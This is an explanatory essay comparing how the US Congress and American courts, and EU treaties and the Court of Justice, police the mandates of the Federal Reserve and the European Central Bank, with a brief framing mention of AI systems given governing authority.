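# Who Polices a Central Bank's Mandate: Congress and the Courts in the United States and the European Union, and the Lessons for AI Systems with Governing Authority

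## Two central bank mandates and who can change them

A central bank is a public institution that manages the money of a country or, in the euro area, of a group of countries. It issues the currency, runs the accounts through which commercial banks pay one another, lends to banks that run short of cash, and sets the short-term interest rate that other rates in the economy tend to follow. When it raises that rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. A cut has the opposite effects. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which Congress created in 1913, is the central bank of the United States. The European Central Bank (ECB), in Frankfurt, shares this work with the national central banks of the European Union countries that use the euro.

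Voters do not elect the people who run central banks. The law instead gives each bank a mandate, which sets the objectives it must pursue, the tasks it may perform, the instruments it may use, and what it is prohibited from doing. When a central bank does something new, someone has to decide whether the mandate covers it. In the United States that has mostly been Congress, and in the European Union mostly courts. Anyone who gives an AI system governing authority, so that its outputs take effect as public decisions, will also have to choose who polices its limits.

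### Why legislatures give up control of interest rates

*Why is the Federal Reserve independent* (Brookings, 2025) describes independence as meaning that neither Congress nor the White House has a say when the Fed sets interest rates, even if politicians complain. The Fed is independent because a rate cut brings jobs and growth fairly soon and inflation later, and an election may fall in between. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, argued in a 2010 speech that such gains may be popular at first but soon disappear, leaving only inflationary pressure. A legislature that knows it may be tempted to cut rates before an election has a reason to give the decision to someone who does not face election.

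Brookings reports that economies with independent central banks tend to have lower and steadier inflation, but names no studies. On its page *Independence*, the ECB also claims extensive empirical support, but it is hardly a neutral party. Even if the correlation is solid, independence may not be the cause, because a public that hates inflation may choose both an independent central bank and governments that keep prices down. The argument from timing does not depend on the correlation, and legislators can check that argument against their own behaviour.

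Bernanke asked for independence with conditions. He said that government should set the goals and that the central bank must show it is pursuing them. Economists call this instrument independence, as opposed to goal independence, because the bank chooses only how to pursue its goals.

Because of that division, control of a central bank depends heavily on the text of its mandate and on whoever can enforce it. A minister can instruct an ordinary agency that strays, or cut its budget. The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) bars the ECB from seeking or taking orders from any government or EU institution, and governments undertake not to try to influence its decision-makers. The ECB also has its own budget, and Congress does not decide what the Fed spends, because the Fed is funded mainly by interest on the government securities it holds.

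The EU treaties give the Union the "definition" of monetary policy as well as its conduct. *The Monetary Policy of the European Central Bank*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, therefore compares the ECB to Humpty Dumpty, for whom words mean whatever he chooses. The comparison goes too far, because the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the ECB's acts. *Judicial review of the ECB and the Federal Reserve* (Letzler and Waibel, 2025) makes this point and concludes that the ECB has faced an exceptional level of judicial review for a central bank. The chapter is right about the structure, however. When nobody may give orders to an institution, a dispute over the extent of its powers has to go to a court or to whoever can rewrite the law.

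### The two texts

Congress set the Fed's goals in a single sentence that it added to the Federal Reserve Act in 1977 (12 U.S.C. 225a), reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*. The Board of Governors and the Federal Open Market Committee, the body that sets interest rates, must keep the long-run growth of money and credit in line with the economy's long-run potential to increase production, in order to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates".

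That makes three goals, but the mandate is usually called "dual". The usual explanation is that lenders who expect stable prices do not demand high long-term rates, so moderate long-term rates tend to follow from stable prices. Employment and price stability can conflict, and the sentence does not rank them. Steelman (2011), in *The Federal Reserve's "Dual Mandate"*, traces the idea of multiple goals back to at least the 1940s and notes that people have long recognised the tension it can create.

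The ECB's objectives are ranked. Article 127(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as published by the European Union (2016), makes price stability the "primary objective". "Without prejudice to" that objective, the central banks must also support the Union's general economic policies to help achieve its wider aims, which include balanced growth, full employment and social progress. The mandate formally belongs to the European System of Central Banks, which consists of the ECB and the national central banks, but in practice it belongs to the ECB's decision-making bodies, which govern that system.

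Suppose an oil shock raises both prices and unemployment. The Fed has to weigh one harm against the other, and its statute doesn't say how much weight to give each. The ECB has to deal with inflation first and may support employment only as far as price stability allows. On paper, then, the ECB has less room to choose. But neither bank's legal mandate defines price stability. Both banks chose to define it as 2 per cent inflation, which is in slight tension with the principle that somebody else sets their goals.

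The treaty also prohibits monetary financing, in which a central bank pays for government spending with money it creates. This prohibition has caused more litigation than the objectives. Article 123 of the same consolidated text (European Union, 2016) forbids the ECB and the national central banks to give overdrafts or any other credit to governments, EU institutions and other public bodies, or to buy debt "directly from them". Publicly owned banks are exempt, so that they can borrow on the same terms as private ones.

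Two arguments support the ban, one political and one economic. The ECB says the ban protects its independence, because a government that can get money from the central bank has a strong motive to pressure it. The economic argument comes from the economists Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace, whose work influenced the rules of the monetary union, according to *Interest rates, not the money supply* (Orphal 2022), a paper from the German think tank Dezernat Zukunft. They reasoned that a government that keeps running deficits will eventually run out of buyers for its debt. The central bank then has to create money to cover the gap, and inflation follows however strict the bank was earlier. The same paper holds that central banks now regard the monetarist view behind this argument as outdated, because they steer the economy through interest rates, not the quantity of money. This criticism affects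 how broadly to read Article 123, but the argument about political pressure still holds.

American law now has much the same rule, but in a statute rather than a treaty. The Federal Reserve's *Section 14. Open-Market Operations* permits the regional Reserve Banks to buy federal debt of any maturity, "but only in the open market". The New York Fed dates the first direct purchase from the Treasury to March 1917, and Congress did not remove a proviso allowing such purchases until 1979, according to the amendment notes in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*.

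### Bond purchases and emergency lending

In a bond purchase, a central bank buys debt securities from investors and pays with money that it creates by crediting the account of the seller's bank. If a government bond will pay €102 in a year, a buyer who pays €100 for it earns 2 per cent. If the central bank's demand pushes the price to €101, the buyer earns about 1 per cent. Other long-term rates tend to fall too. Central banks buy bonds to lower these rates when the short-term rate is already too close to zero to cut much further.

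Under the ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme, which began in 2015, the euro area's central banks bought government bonds on the secondary market, meaning from investors who already held them. For example, a German insurer might buy a federal bond at auction and later sell it to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The government gets its money from the insurer, so the wording of Article 123 does not cover the transaction. But the insurer may pay more at the auction because it knows a very large buyer is waiting, and to that extent the central bank lowers the government's borrowing costs.

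The Cambridge chapter reports that the programme made the ECB the largest creditor of the euro area's member states, and argues that its effect on asset prices redistributed a good deal of income. According to Letzler and Waibel, critics in Germany and elsewhere alleged that the ECB's purchases helped indebted countries such as Ireland and Greece at the expense of creditor countries such as Germany and the Netherlands. A purchase can serve price stability and also have these effects, so a test based only on the bank's purpose will give a different answer from one based on effects.

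According to the chapter, national central banks usually buy government bonds directly, while the ECB had to work around a ban on doing so. This contrast does not hold for the United States, where section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act also requires the Federal Reserve to buy government bonds on the open market.

Emergency lending raises the separate problem of who gets rescued. In ordinary times the Fed lends to solvent banks against collateral. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act also lets it lend to nonbank borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress added the provision in July 1932, after thousands of banks had failed and Fed officials had become concerned that sound borrowers could not get loans, according to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*.

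The provision was then almost forgotten until the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Reserve*, counts six broad lending facilities that the Fed created under it and says five were used. More controversially, the Fed also gave tailored help to four firms that it considered too big to fail: AIG, Bear Stearns, Citigroup and Bank of America. When unelected officials lend to a single insurer such as AIG, they prevent a collapse that might spread, but they also spare the company and its creditors the consequences of its decisions, while a rival they did not choose gets nothing.

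The current text of section 13, as published by the Federal Reserve, addresses some of the complaint. At least five members of the Board must vote for a programme, the Treasury Secretary must approve it beforehand, and it must have "broad-based eligibility", which excludes a facility built to save one company. Insolvent firms may not borrow. The Board must report each loan to two congressional committees within seven days, with the recipient's name and the terms, and update the report every 30 days. The St. Louis Fed's *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained* notes that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added the requirements of Treasury approval and broad eligibility. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Fed lent to corporations and municipalities under these rules.

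The ECB's Statute has no clause quite like section 13(3). The Statute permits lending to banks and other market participants against adequate collateral, whether or not there is an emergency. National central banks may also take on other functions at their own liability, unless the ECB's Governing Council finds, by two thirds of the votes cast, that these interfere with the work of the European System of Central Banks.

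### Four things a law can limit

Arguments about whether a central bank has exceeded its powers often go wrong because people mean different things by a "limit". A law can restrict the objectives a bank pursues, the tasks it performs, the instruments it uses, or the people who hold office in it. US and EU law both restrict all four, but unevenly.

| What the law limits | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
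|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Employment, stable prices and moderate long-term rates, unranked | Price stability first, support for general economic policies second |
| Tasks | Monetary policy, bank supervision and regulation, payments | Monetary policy, foreign exchange operations, official reserves, payments; supervision where the Council of member governments confers it unanimously, and never of insurers |
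| Instruments | A list of assets it may buy; emergency loans under section 13(3) | Market operations, secured lending, minimum reserves, and other methods by a two-thirds vote; no credit to public bodies |
| Office-holders | Governors serve 14 years; the President may remove them for cause | Executive Board members serve 8 years, once; only the Court of Justice may retire them early |

The row on instruments does not fit the ECB's reputation as the more tightly bound of the two. Section 14 lists what the Fed may buy, including federal debt, debt that a federal agency issues or guarantees, some short-term municipal debt and gold, but not ordinary corporate bonds. The ECB's Statute refers to "marketable instruments" in general, and lets the Governing Council adopt other methods "as it sees fit" if they respect the objectives. The ECB was therefore able to run a corporate bond programme as part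 of its normal asset purchases, while the Fed had to declare an emergency and get the Treasury's consent to support corporate credit in 2020.

Limits on office-holders are different because they protect the bank as much as they restrain it. Fed governors cannot be removed over their policy views, the Federal Reserve explains, and their terms are long and staggered so that no single president can quickly replace the Board. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the for-cause protection by five votes to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) that on the same day the Court let the President dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will. The ECB's rules are stricter. Only the Governing Council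 or the Executive Board can ask the Court of Justice to remove a member of the Executive Board, and only for incapacity or serious misconduct. If the American case had gone the other way, a president could have changed monetary policy by dismissing governors, without changing the Fed's objectives, tasks or instruments.

### A statute and a treaty

Congress wrote the Fed's mandate and can rewrite it by ordinary legislation. In the original Act of 1913, Congress reserved the right to "amend, alter, or repeal" the Act, and that sentence remains unchanged in the Federal Reserve's *Section 31. Reservation of right to amend*. Congress added the present goals by amendment in 1977.

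The ECB's mandate is primary law, meaning the treaties and their protocols, which rank above any legislation the Union passes. Despite its name, the ECB's Statute is a protocol annexed to the treaties, and changing its core requires the agreement of every member state, a protection lawyers call entrenchment. However, Article 129 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the European Parliament and the Council to amend some of the Statute's articles by the ordinary legislative procedure. These include Article 18 on market operations and lending, but not the articles on objectives, independence and monetary financing.

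Congress can change the Federal Reserve's mandate by ordinary statute, but that may not make the mandate easy to amend. Brookings observes that no bill to alter the Fed's mandate or governance has gone very far, although Congress did tighten emergency lending in 2010. Whether the European Central Bank's mandate is impossible to amend depends on the routes that the treaties leave open and how governments have used them.

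## How Congress widens and narrows the Federal Reserve's powers

In the century after 1913, Congress made 18 or 19 major revisions to the Federal Reserve Act, depending on the count. In 1977 it wrote the sentence that sets the Fed's goals, and it has not changed that sentence since. Most of the revisions deal with what the Fed may lend, buy, pay out or keep secret, and they tend to follow a crisis. Members of Congress also influence the Fed by proposing changes that never pass.

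In *The Myth of Independence*, the political scientist Sarah Binder and the investment manager Mark Spindel argue that Congress and the Fed depend on each other. The Fed needs Congress because Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve Act. Congress needs the Fed to act quickly in a crisis and to take the blame if things go badly. They describe a cycle in which the economy turns down, members of Congress blame the Fed, and Congress then revises the Act, often giving the Fed more power and demanding more disclosure in return.

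This account conflicts with the usual explanation of central bank independence, that legislators limit their own power because they know they will be tempted to cut rates before an election. In an interview, the Mercatus Center's *Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel on Fed History*, Binder asked why politicians who want re-election would give up something that could help them get it. She thinks they delegate because they want someone to blame. If legislators delegated to restrain themselves, they should leave the Fed alone when high rates hurt, but if they wanted someone to blame, they should attack it. The bills introduced in Congress support Binder's explanation, but the evidence from enacted laws is more mixed.

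### Hearings and bills

Complaints about the Fed are usually first raised formally at a congressional hearing. In 1975 Congress began requiring the Fed to announce money growth targets in advance and report on its progress, and the Humphrey-Hawkins Act of 1978 formalized the arrangement. The Fed now sends Congress a written report twice a year, and its chair testifies before the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee.

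At these hearings, members can ask the chair for an explanation, put an accusation on the public record and prepare the ground for a bill, but they cannot order the chair to change an interest rate. The explanations vary in quality. The Cato Institute's *Make the Fed's Report to Congress Worth Reading* calls the Fed's written report "borderline useless" because it mostly repeats public data. In the July 2026 report, the Fed acknowledged that the standard formulas it tracks called for a slightly higher interest rate, but gave no specific reason for the gap. In September it raised its target range to 3.75 to 4 per cent. Cato, a libertarian think tank that favours such formulas, wants Congress to make the Fed explain any departure from them.

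Many hearings are performances for voters. David Beckworth, who interviewed Binder and Spindel for the Mercatus Center, recalled telling a senator's staff after the financial crisis that the Fed's actions had not been crazy, then watching the senator attack Fed chair Ben Bernanke on the Senate floor. Someone later told him that the senator was trying to please voters at home. Binder agreed that this was a performance but thought it did harm, because monetary policy works partly through people's belief that the Fed will keep its promises.

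Members of Congress can also use hearings to question directly whether the Fed has exceeded its mandate. When Kevin Warsh first appeared before Congress as Fed chair in July 2026, French Hill, chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, told him that the Fed's treatment of digital assets and its attempts at climate regulation had gone "far beyond the boundaries of what Congress has authorized", according to the committee's *Chairman Hill*. By then the complaint was partly out of date. The Congressional Research Service had reported in January that the Fed, under a new vice chair for supervision, had withdrawn its guidance on climate risk and was making it easier for banks to deal in crypto-assets. New officials had made both changes without a new statute.

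Binder and Spindel's *How Congress Governs the Federal Reserve* (Bloomberg View, 2017), a summary of their book, counts 879 bills on the Fed's powers, structure and governance, introduced by 333 members of Congress from 1947 to 2014. The number was low in the late 1980s and the 1990s, when the economy did well, and jumped after the financial crisis that began in 2007. In bad times most of the bills would limit the Fed's discretion, though some would give it more power. Democrats tend to attack the Fed when unemployment is high, while Republicans have often asked for a single goal of low inflation.

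Binder and Spindel report in *Independence and accountability* that House Democrats with narrow majorities in their districts are more likely than others to sponsor bills about the Fed. This fits the blame account particularly well, because the size of members' majorities shouldn't matter if they were only trying to correct the Fed's mistakes.

In the slides for *The Myth of Independence*, Binder and Spindel also compare the number of bills in each quarter from 1973 to 2014 with unemployment and the Fed's rate decisions. More bills appear in the quarter after a rate rise (coefficient 0.47, standard error 0.16). If this is the kind of model that statisticians normally use for counts, a rate rise is followed by about 60 per cent more bills. The link with rising unemployment is weaker (0.40, standard error 0.21). The model leaves out inflation. The Fed raises rates when prices are rising fast,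 and voters dislike inflation too, so some of the extra bills may be a reaction to inflation and not to the rate rise.

Introducing a bill is easy, so the number of bills measures irritation with the Fed better than it measures danger to it. Enacted reforms are a stricter test. Bloomberg View counts 18 major episodes of reform in the Fed's first century, and a Cato Institute review of Binder and Spindel's book counts 19 revisions up to 2010. Binder and Spindel find that Congress is more likely to amend the Act when inflation or unemployment is high, and when one party controls both Congress and the White House, because voters then know whom to reward. These findings rest on few cases, so they are less secure than those about bills.

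### What the main amendments changed

The Fed of 1913 was a loose federation whose twelve regional Reserve Banks could each follow their own monetary policy. After the Fed failed to prevent the Great Depression, Congress shifted power from the regional banks to Washington. The Banking Act of 1935 replaced the old Federal Reserve Board with the present Board of Governors. The Act moved the Board further from the President's cabinet by removing the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks. It also gave the Federal Open Market Committee, in which the governors hold seven of the twelve votes, control over buying and selling bonds, and required the Reserve Banks to follow the committee's decisions.

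In 1977 Congress first added explicit goals for employment and prices to the Federal Reserve Act, and in 1978 it set the schedule for the Fed's reports and testimony. Together, these amendments gave members a standard to hold the Fed to and a regular occasion for doing so, although the standard is loose because Congress did not rank the goals.

In 2006, Congress widened the Fed's powers with a much more technical change, allowing it to pay banks interest on their reserves, the balances they keep at the Fed, from October 2011. During the financial crisis, the law that set up the Treasury's bank rescue fund moved the starting date forward to October 2008. A bank that can earn 3 per cent at the Fed has no reason to lend its spare cash to another bank for much less, so the Fed can hold market rates up even when banks have far more reserves than they need. Without this power, it would have had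 to sell bonds to raise rates. Interest on reserves therefore made it much easier for the Fed to buy bonds on a huge scale, although Congress had not voted on bond purchases.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 both narrowed and widened the Fed's powers. Section 13(3), the emergency lending provision, had allowed loans to any "individual, partnership, or corporation". Congress replaced those words with the present test of broad-based eligibility, under which a loan like the one to AIG in 2008 would be unlawful. The Act also required the Fed to publish details of its lending to banks and its open-market transactions after a delay of about two years. But it made the Fed the supervisor of the largest financial firms, even though many members of Congress blamed the Fed for having supervised them badly. Congress did not change the section that permits the Fed's bond purchases, which had already begun.

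The CARES Act of March 2020 is harder to classify. It gave the Treasury $500 billion, of which at least $454 billion could support lending facilities set up by the Fed. Treasury money would absorb the first losses, so the Fed could lend several times as much. Congress left section 13(3) in place and specified that its requirements on collateral and borrower solvency still applied. The Fed had announced its facilities for large companies, backed by other Treasury money, on March 23, four days before the Act became law. So Congress was partly endorsing and enlarging an effort the Fed had already begun. Congress pushed harder on lending to municipalities and mid-sized businesses, directing the Treasury Secretary to seek a programme for states and cities.

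Congress reversed itself in December 2020, after Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had already declined to extend most of the programmes despite the Fed's public objection. Section 1005 and adjacent sections of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, took back about $429 billion of unused money and stopped new lending through the CARES-backed facilities at the end of the year, with a few extra days for pending loans to mid-sized businesses. Congress also barred the Treasury from using its own reserve fund to restart the same facilities, except for one that dated from the 2008 crisis. Senator Pat Toomey had wanted to forbid similar facilities as well, but Democrats resisted and the narrower wording passed. Congress left Section 13(3) unchanged, so the Fed can still set up a comparable programme if the Treasury Secretary agrees.

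Congress made several of these changes in laws about something else. The change to interest on reserves was part of a bank rescue, and the end of pandemic lending was part of a spending bill. Congress also helped pay for a highway bill in 2015 by taking funds from the Fed's surplus, the capital that the Fed builds up from its earnings. The Congressional Research Service lists two later laws that reduced the surplus again. Binder and Spindel doubt that the Fed would have been such an easy target in 2015 if its public standing had been higher.

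### Threats that never become law

Fed officials pay attention to bills that have little chance of passing. In 1982 the Fed's chair, Paul Volcker, had kept interest rates very high to break inflation, and unemployment was rising. Binder and Spindel quote him telling colleagues that if they got their decision wrong, "we are going to have legislation next year without a doubt". They also argue that political support made the high rates possible, contrary to the usual story that Volcker succeeded because the Fed was independent. In the meeting transcripts of 1979 and 1980, he tells colleagues that the administration is ready for a strong programme and that the Fed has political support. On their reading, the Fed had to worry once that support began to fade.

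The 2 per cent inflation target is a better documented case. When the Federal Open Market Committee privately discussed such a target in 1996, Alan Greenspan, then the chair, warned that it would cause trouble if word of it got out of the room. He said that unelected officials had no right to make such a basic choice, and that if they tried, "our mandate would get remarkably altered". In 2009 Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, objected that a target for inflation but not for employment would suggest that the Fed did not care about jobs. At the committee's December 2010 meeting, however, one participant thought politicians might welcome a target. The Fed announced one in January 2012.

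In this case the Fed seems to have limited itself for about sixteen years because of what Congress might do. Binder and Spindel admit that nobody can be sure how the Fed would have acted without the pressure. Greenspan may also have wanted to keep his freedom of action. The pressure was hard for outsiders to see because the Fed publishes its meeting transcripts only after five years.

The Senate can apply pressure too, because it must confirm the governors. Binder and Spindel note that Republicans blocked one of President Biden's nominees over her views on climate policy. Congress can also discourage others from interfering with the Fed. Williams (2026) reported in *House Republicans rally around regional Fed banks* that members of both parties defended the regional Reserve Banks when plans to merge them seemed possible in June 2026.

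### Why most bills fail

A bill to amend the Federal Reserve Act must pass the House and the Senate in the same form. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster most bills, holding them up unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. If both chambers pass the bill, the President can veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule, but they may contain only provisions that mainly affect spending or revenue.

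The Senate's 60-vote rule has helped protect the Fed from wider audits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, may examine much of what the Fed does, but a 1978 law bars it from reviewing monetary policy decisions. Auditing the Fed is often seen as a Republican cause, though Binder and Spindel found that Democrats had sponsored twice as many audit measures over seventy years. The House passed a bill to lift the restriction by 327 votes to 98 in 2012 and by 333 to 92 in 2014. In January 2016 senators voted 53 to 44 to take up a similar bill, but it died because it needed 60 votes.

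Congress has not passed any of the bills to remove the Fed's employment goal, which Senator Connie Mack proposed in 1995, Representative Mike Pence in 2010 and Representative Kevin Brady in 2012. Orrick's *House lawmakers reintroduce bill to end the Fed's dual mandate* (2025) reported the return of the latest version, French Hill's Price Stability Act, in September 2025. According to LegiList's bill-tracking page, *Price Stability Act of 2025* (2025), the committee that Hill chairs approved the bill by 30 votes to 21 in May 2026 and sent it to the full House in June.

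Hill (2026), in *Inflation Is Stealing from Americans, but the Price Stability Act Can Help*, says the Fed admits it cannot directly measure maximum employment, which depends largely on things other than monetary policy. He argues that the employment goal has encouraged the Fed to tolerate inflation for the sake of short-term employment, and that the Fed's tools cannot cure structural unemployment, which comes from a mismatch between workers and jobs. He is right about structural unemployment, but the employment goal matters most in a recession, when people lose jobs because spending has fallen and lower rates can help. Hill also cites the European Central Bank as a model, but his bill would delete the employment goal, while the European treaties keep it and rank it below price stability.

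The bill may not even produce the single goal its sponsors describe. As introduced, the *Price Stability Act of 2025* strikes "maximum employment" but leaves "moderate long-term interest rates" beside stable prices. The interest-rate goal may matter little in practice. The committee vote is a worse sign for the bill, because a proposal that passes committee so narrowly is unlikely to win the votes of the Democratic senators it would need.

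Congress has considered several other changes in 2025 and 2026. Only two of those in the table have passed, both as small parts of much larger laws.

| Subject | Proposal | Outcome by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Remove maximum employment | House committee approved it; no sign of a vote by the full House |
| Interest on reserves | Stop the payments, through an amendment to the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2026 | Senate did not adopt it |
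| Interest on reserves | Stop the payments and use the savings for health care, August 2026 | A sponsor's plan only |
| Audits | Let Congress's auditors review monetary policy | Reintroduced in 2025; no sign of passage |
| Digital currency | Bar the Fed from issuing a digital dollar until the end of 2030 | Law since July 2026, in a housing act |
| Funding of the consumer finance regulator | Lower the cap on what the Fed must transfer to it | Law since 2025, in a budget act |

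The proposals on interest arose because the payments affect the federal budget. The Fed normally hands its profits to the Treasury. After it raised rates in 2022 and 2023, it paid out more interest than its bonds earned, and the Congressional Research Service reports that most of the transfers stopped for a time. *GOP lawmaker targets Fed interest payments to banks* (Boudreaux, 2026) describes one Republican's plan to end the payments and put the money towards his health care bill. Because the plan affects the budget, its supporters might be able to avoid the filibuster. The Fed could then lose its main method of setting interest rates as a side effect of a health bill.

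Congress took longer to ban a digital dollar than the final vote suggests. A digital dollar would be a central bank digital currency, which the public could hold as a direct claim on the central bank, whereas a bank deposit is a claim on a private bank. Opponents fear that the government could watch or restrict people's spending, and that depositors would pull their money out of ordinary banks in a panic. The House debated a ban in May 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024). It passed another in July 2025 by only 219 votes to 210, with two Democrats in favour, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Leaders Add Central Bank Crypto Ban to Defense Policy Bill* (2025), and then added the ban to its defence bill. None of these attempts became law.

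The digital currency ban succeeded once its supporters attached it to a popular housing bill. Baker McKenzie's *The Digital Dollar Freeze* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill on June 22, 2026, and the House passed it the next day by 358 votes to 32. President Trump cancelled the signing ceremony at the last moment, although the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) had supported the bill and the ban in March. Mondaq's *21st Century ROAD To Housing Act Becomes Law* reports that the bill became law without his signature on July 11, after the ten days that the Constitution gives a president to sign or veto a bill. The House vote was well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

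The digital dollar is a weak test of whether Congress can restrain an unwilling central bank, because Congress forbade something that neither Powell nor Warsh wanted to do. Powell told Congress in 2025 that the Fed would not develop a digital dollar while he was chair, and Warsh called it a "bad policy choice" before he took over. Congress also compromised on the ban's scope. The 2025 House bill, the *Anti-CBDC Surveillance State Act*, would have barred the Fed from studying or testing a digital currency and barred Reserve Banks from keeping accounts for individuals. The new law bans a retail digital currency, and only until the end of 2030.

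Because the ban expires, Baker McKenzie may go too far in concluding that any future digital dollar will need explicit approval from Congress. An *Amendment to H.R. 7006* (2026), which Representative Cloud of Texas offered in January, would have recorded Congress's view that the Fed has no authority to issue a digital currency unless Congress grants it. If Congress neither renews the ban nor settles whether the Fed needs its approval, the old uncertainty could return in 2031.

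Members of Congress can also call for a new boundary between the Fed and the Treasury without legislating. Until 1951 the Fed kept interest rates low to help the Treasury finance the debt from the Second World War. The two institutions ended the practice through an agreement, the Treasury-Fed Accord, and Congress did not have to amend the Act. The Accord is one of the most important limits in the Fed's history, but its parties could abandon it without asking Congress. PYMNTS's *GOP Lawmakers Push for New Fed-Treasury Accord* (2026) describes a House hearing in March 2026 at which Frank Lucas, who chairs a task force on monetary policy, promised a resolution calling for formal talks between the Fed and the Treasury.

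### Has the Fed outgrown its statute?

If Congress amends the Act only occasionally, mostly after crises, the Fed's activities can move far from what the legislators of 1913 or 1935 intended. The law professor Lev Menand thinks this has happened. His paper *The Logic and Limits of the Federal Reserve Act* starts from the fact that private banks create most of the money in the American economy. When a bank makes a loan, it credits the borrower's account, and the new deposit is new money. Menand argues that Congress set up the Fed to administer this system and gave it a connected set of tools for the single purpose of ensuring that banks create enough money to keep the economy's resources in use.

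He attributes the trouble to shadow banks, firms that issue close substitutes for bank deposits without a bank charter. Money market fund shares are an example, since investors expect to get their cash back on demand. The Fed's tools work through banks, so they became less effective as shadow banking grew, and the Fed improvised. In 2008 it lent $30 billion to support the securities dealer Bear Stearns and committed $123 billion to AIG. In 2019 it lent hundreds of billions to securities dealers to prevent a breakdown in the money market. In 2020 it bought more than $2 trillion of financial assets to keep markets working, and its new programmes could lend or invest up to $500 billion for state and local governments, $600 billion for mid-sized businesses and non-profit organisations, and $750 billion for large companies.

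Menand points out that borrowers of this last kind usually get government loans from executive agencies, which spend money Congress has appropriated. When the Fed lends to them, it uses money it creates, and Congress has less say over who gets it. He also thinks the extra work makes the Fed worse at its main job. He wants Congress to modernise the Federal Reserve Act and banking laws so that the Fed no longer has to make up for gaps in them.

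His argument is strongest for the Fed's lending in 2019, when there was no general crisis, and for its long series of bond purchases. It is weaker for emergency loans, because Congress opened section 13(3) to nonbank borrowers in 1932 and kept the provision in 2010 after seeing how the Fed had used it. The law has allowed lending outside the banking system for most of the Fed's history, even if Congress expected it to be rare.

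The opposing view is that Congress knew about all this and accepted it. In 2010, after the Fed had bought hundreds of billions of dollars of mortgage securities, Congress amended the Act's rules for emergency loans but not those for asset purchases. In 2020 it supplied money for loans to companies and cities. Even Hill, who accuses the Fed of mission creep, said at Warsh's hearing that Congress had "repeatedly drafted the Fed into being its enabler" by running deficits that the Fed's purchases made easier to finance.

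The pandemic programmes are good evidence of consent because Congress voted for them, though its vote in December 2020 shows that it meant the consent to be temporary. Silence about bond purchases is much weaker evidence. Forty-one senators can block a bill that most of Congress wants, as the audit vote of 2016 nearly illustrates, so the absence of a law may mean only that opponents of the purchases lacked 60 votes in the Senate. American courts sometimes infer approval when Congress re-enacts a provision knowing how an agency interprets it, but they are wary of drawing conclusions from mere inaction. Even clear consent would answer only part of Menand's case, because the Fed may be badly equipped for its wider role even if Congress makes that role lawful by accepting it.

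## Why American courts seldom decide what the Federal Reserve may do

When Congress is silent, courts seldom settle whether the Fed has exceeded its statute, though they routinely settle such questions for other agencies. Nobody has yet won a lawsuit over an interest rate decision, and the Supreme Court has never heard one. *Judging the Fed*, Ostrowski's 2021 survey of the case law, attributes this partly to rules that judges have made and partly to practical obstacles that keep people from suing. A borrower, investors, members of Congress and a shareholder have all sued, and the courts turned them away for different reasons.

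### A borrower who objected to high rates

The leading case dates from the late 1920s, when the New York Fed pushed up interest rates by selling securities and raising its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks. A borrower named Raichle sued, complaining that the Bank had created an artificial shortage of money, that economic conditions did not justify higher rates, and that he now had to pay them.

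In *Raichle v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (1929), Judge Augustus Hand found that the Bank had legal authority to sell securities on the open market, set its discount rate and refuse certain loans, but he declined to consider whether it had used these powers wisely. He wrote that the money market often changes from hour to hour, so the trouble would usually be over before a court could diagnose it, and that correcting a discount rate by court order seemed "almost grotesque". A Reserve Bank that set rates too high committed no legal wrong "even though its policy may be mistaken and its judgment bad".

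Letzler and Waibel write that this appeals court decision still broadly reflects the law. But it is narrower than its reputation suggests, because Hand did decide whether the Bank had the authority to act. If a Reserve Bank bought ordinary company shares, which section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act does not list, his point about speed would not justify refusing the case, because the list of permitted assets doesn't change from hour to hour.

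The Supreme Court had also shown in 1921 that a Reserve Bank could go too far. Some small state banks had stayed outside the Federal Reserve System so that they could charge higher fees than the Fed allowed. One of them alleged that the local Reserve Bank was saving up its cheques and presenting them in batches that could exceed its cash, to ruin it or force it to join. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that Congress had not meant to sanction "this sort of warfare" on banks that the states had lawfully created. Raichle relied on this case, but Hand thought that the policy arguments favoured a Reserve Bank when it was managing credit for the whole market.

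Ostrowski argues that Hand's reasoning is stronger now that the Federal Open Market Committee makes these decisions. In 1929 a court was one of the few public checks on the privately owned Reserve Banks, but public officials now hold most of the committee's votes. The committee's decisions also fit poorly into American administrative law. Letzler and Waibel explain that they are instructions to the Fed's own traders, so they are neither regulations nor rulings on a particular person's case. Courts could in theory review them for rationality but do not.

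### Investors with a complaint that everyone shares

To have standing to sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show that they have a particular injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would remedy it. All three are hard to show in a challenge to monetary policy because it affects almost everyone.

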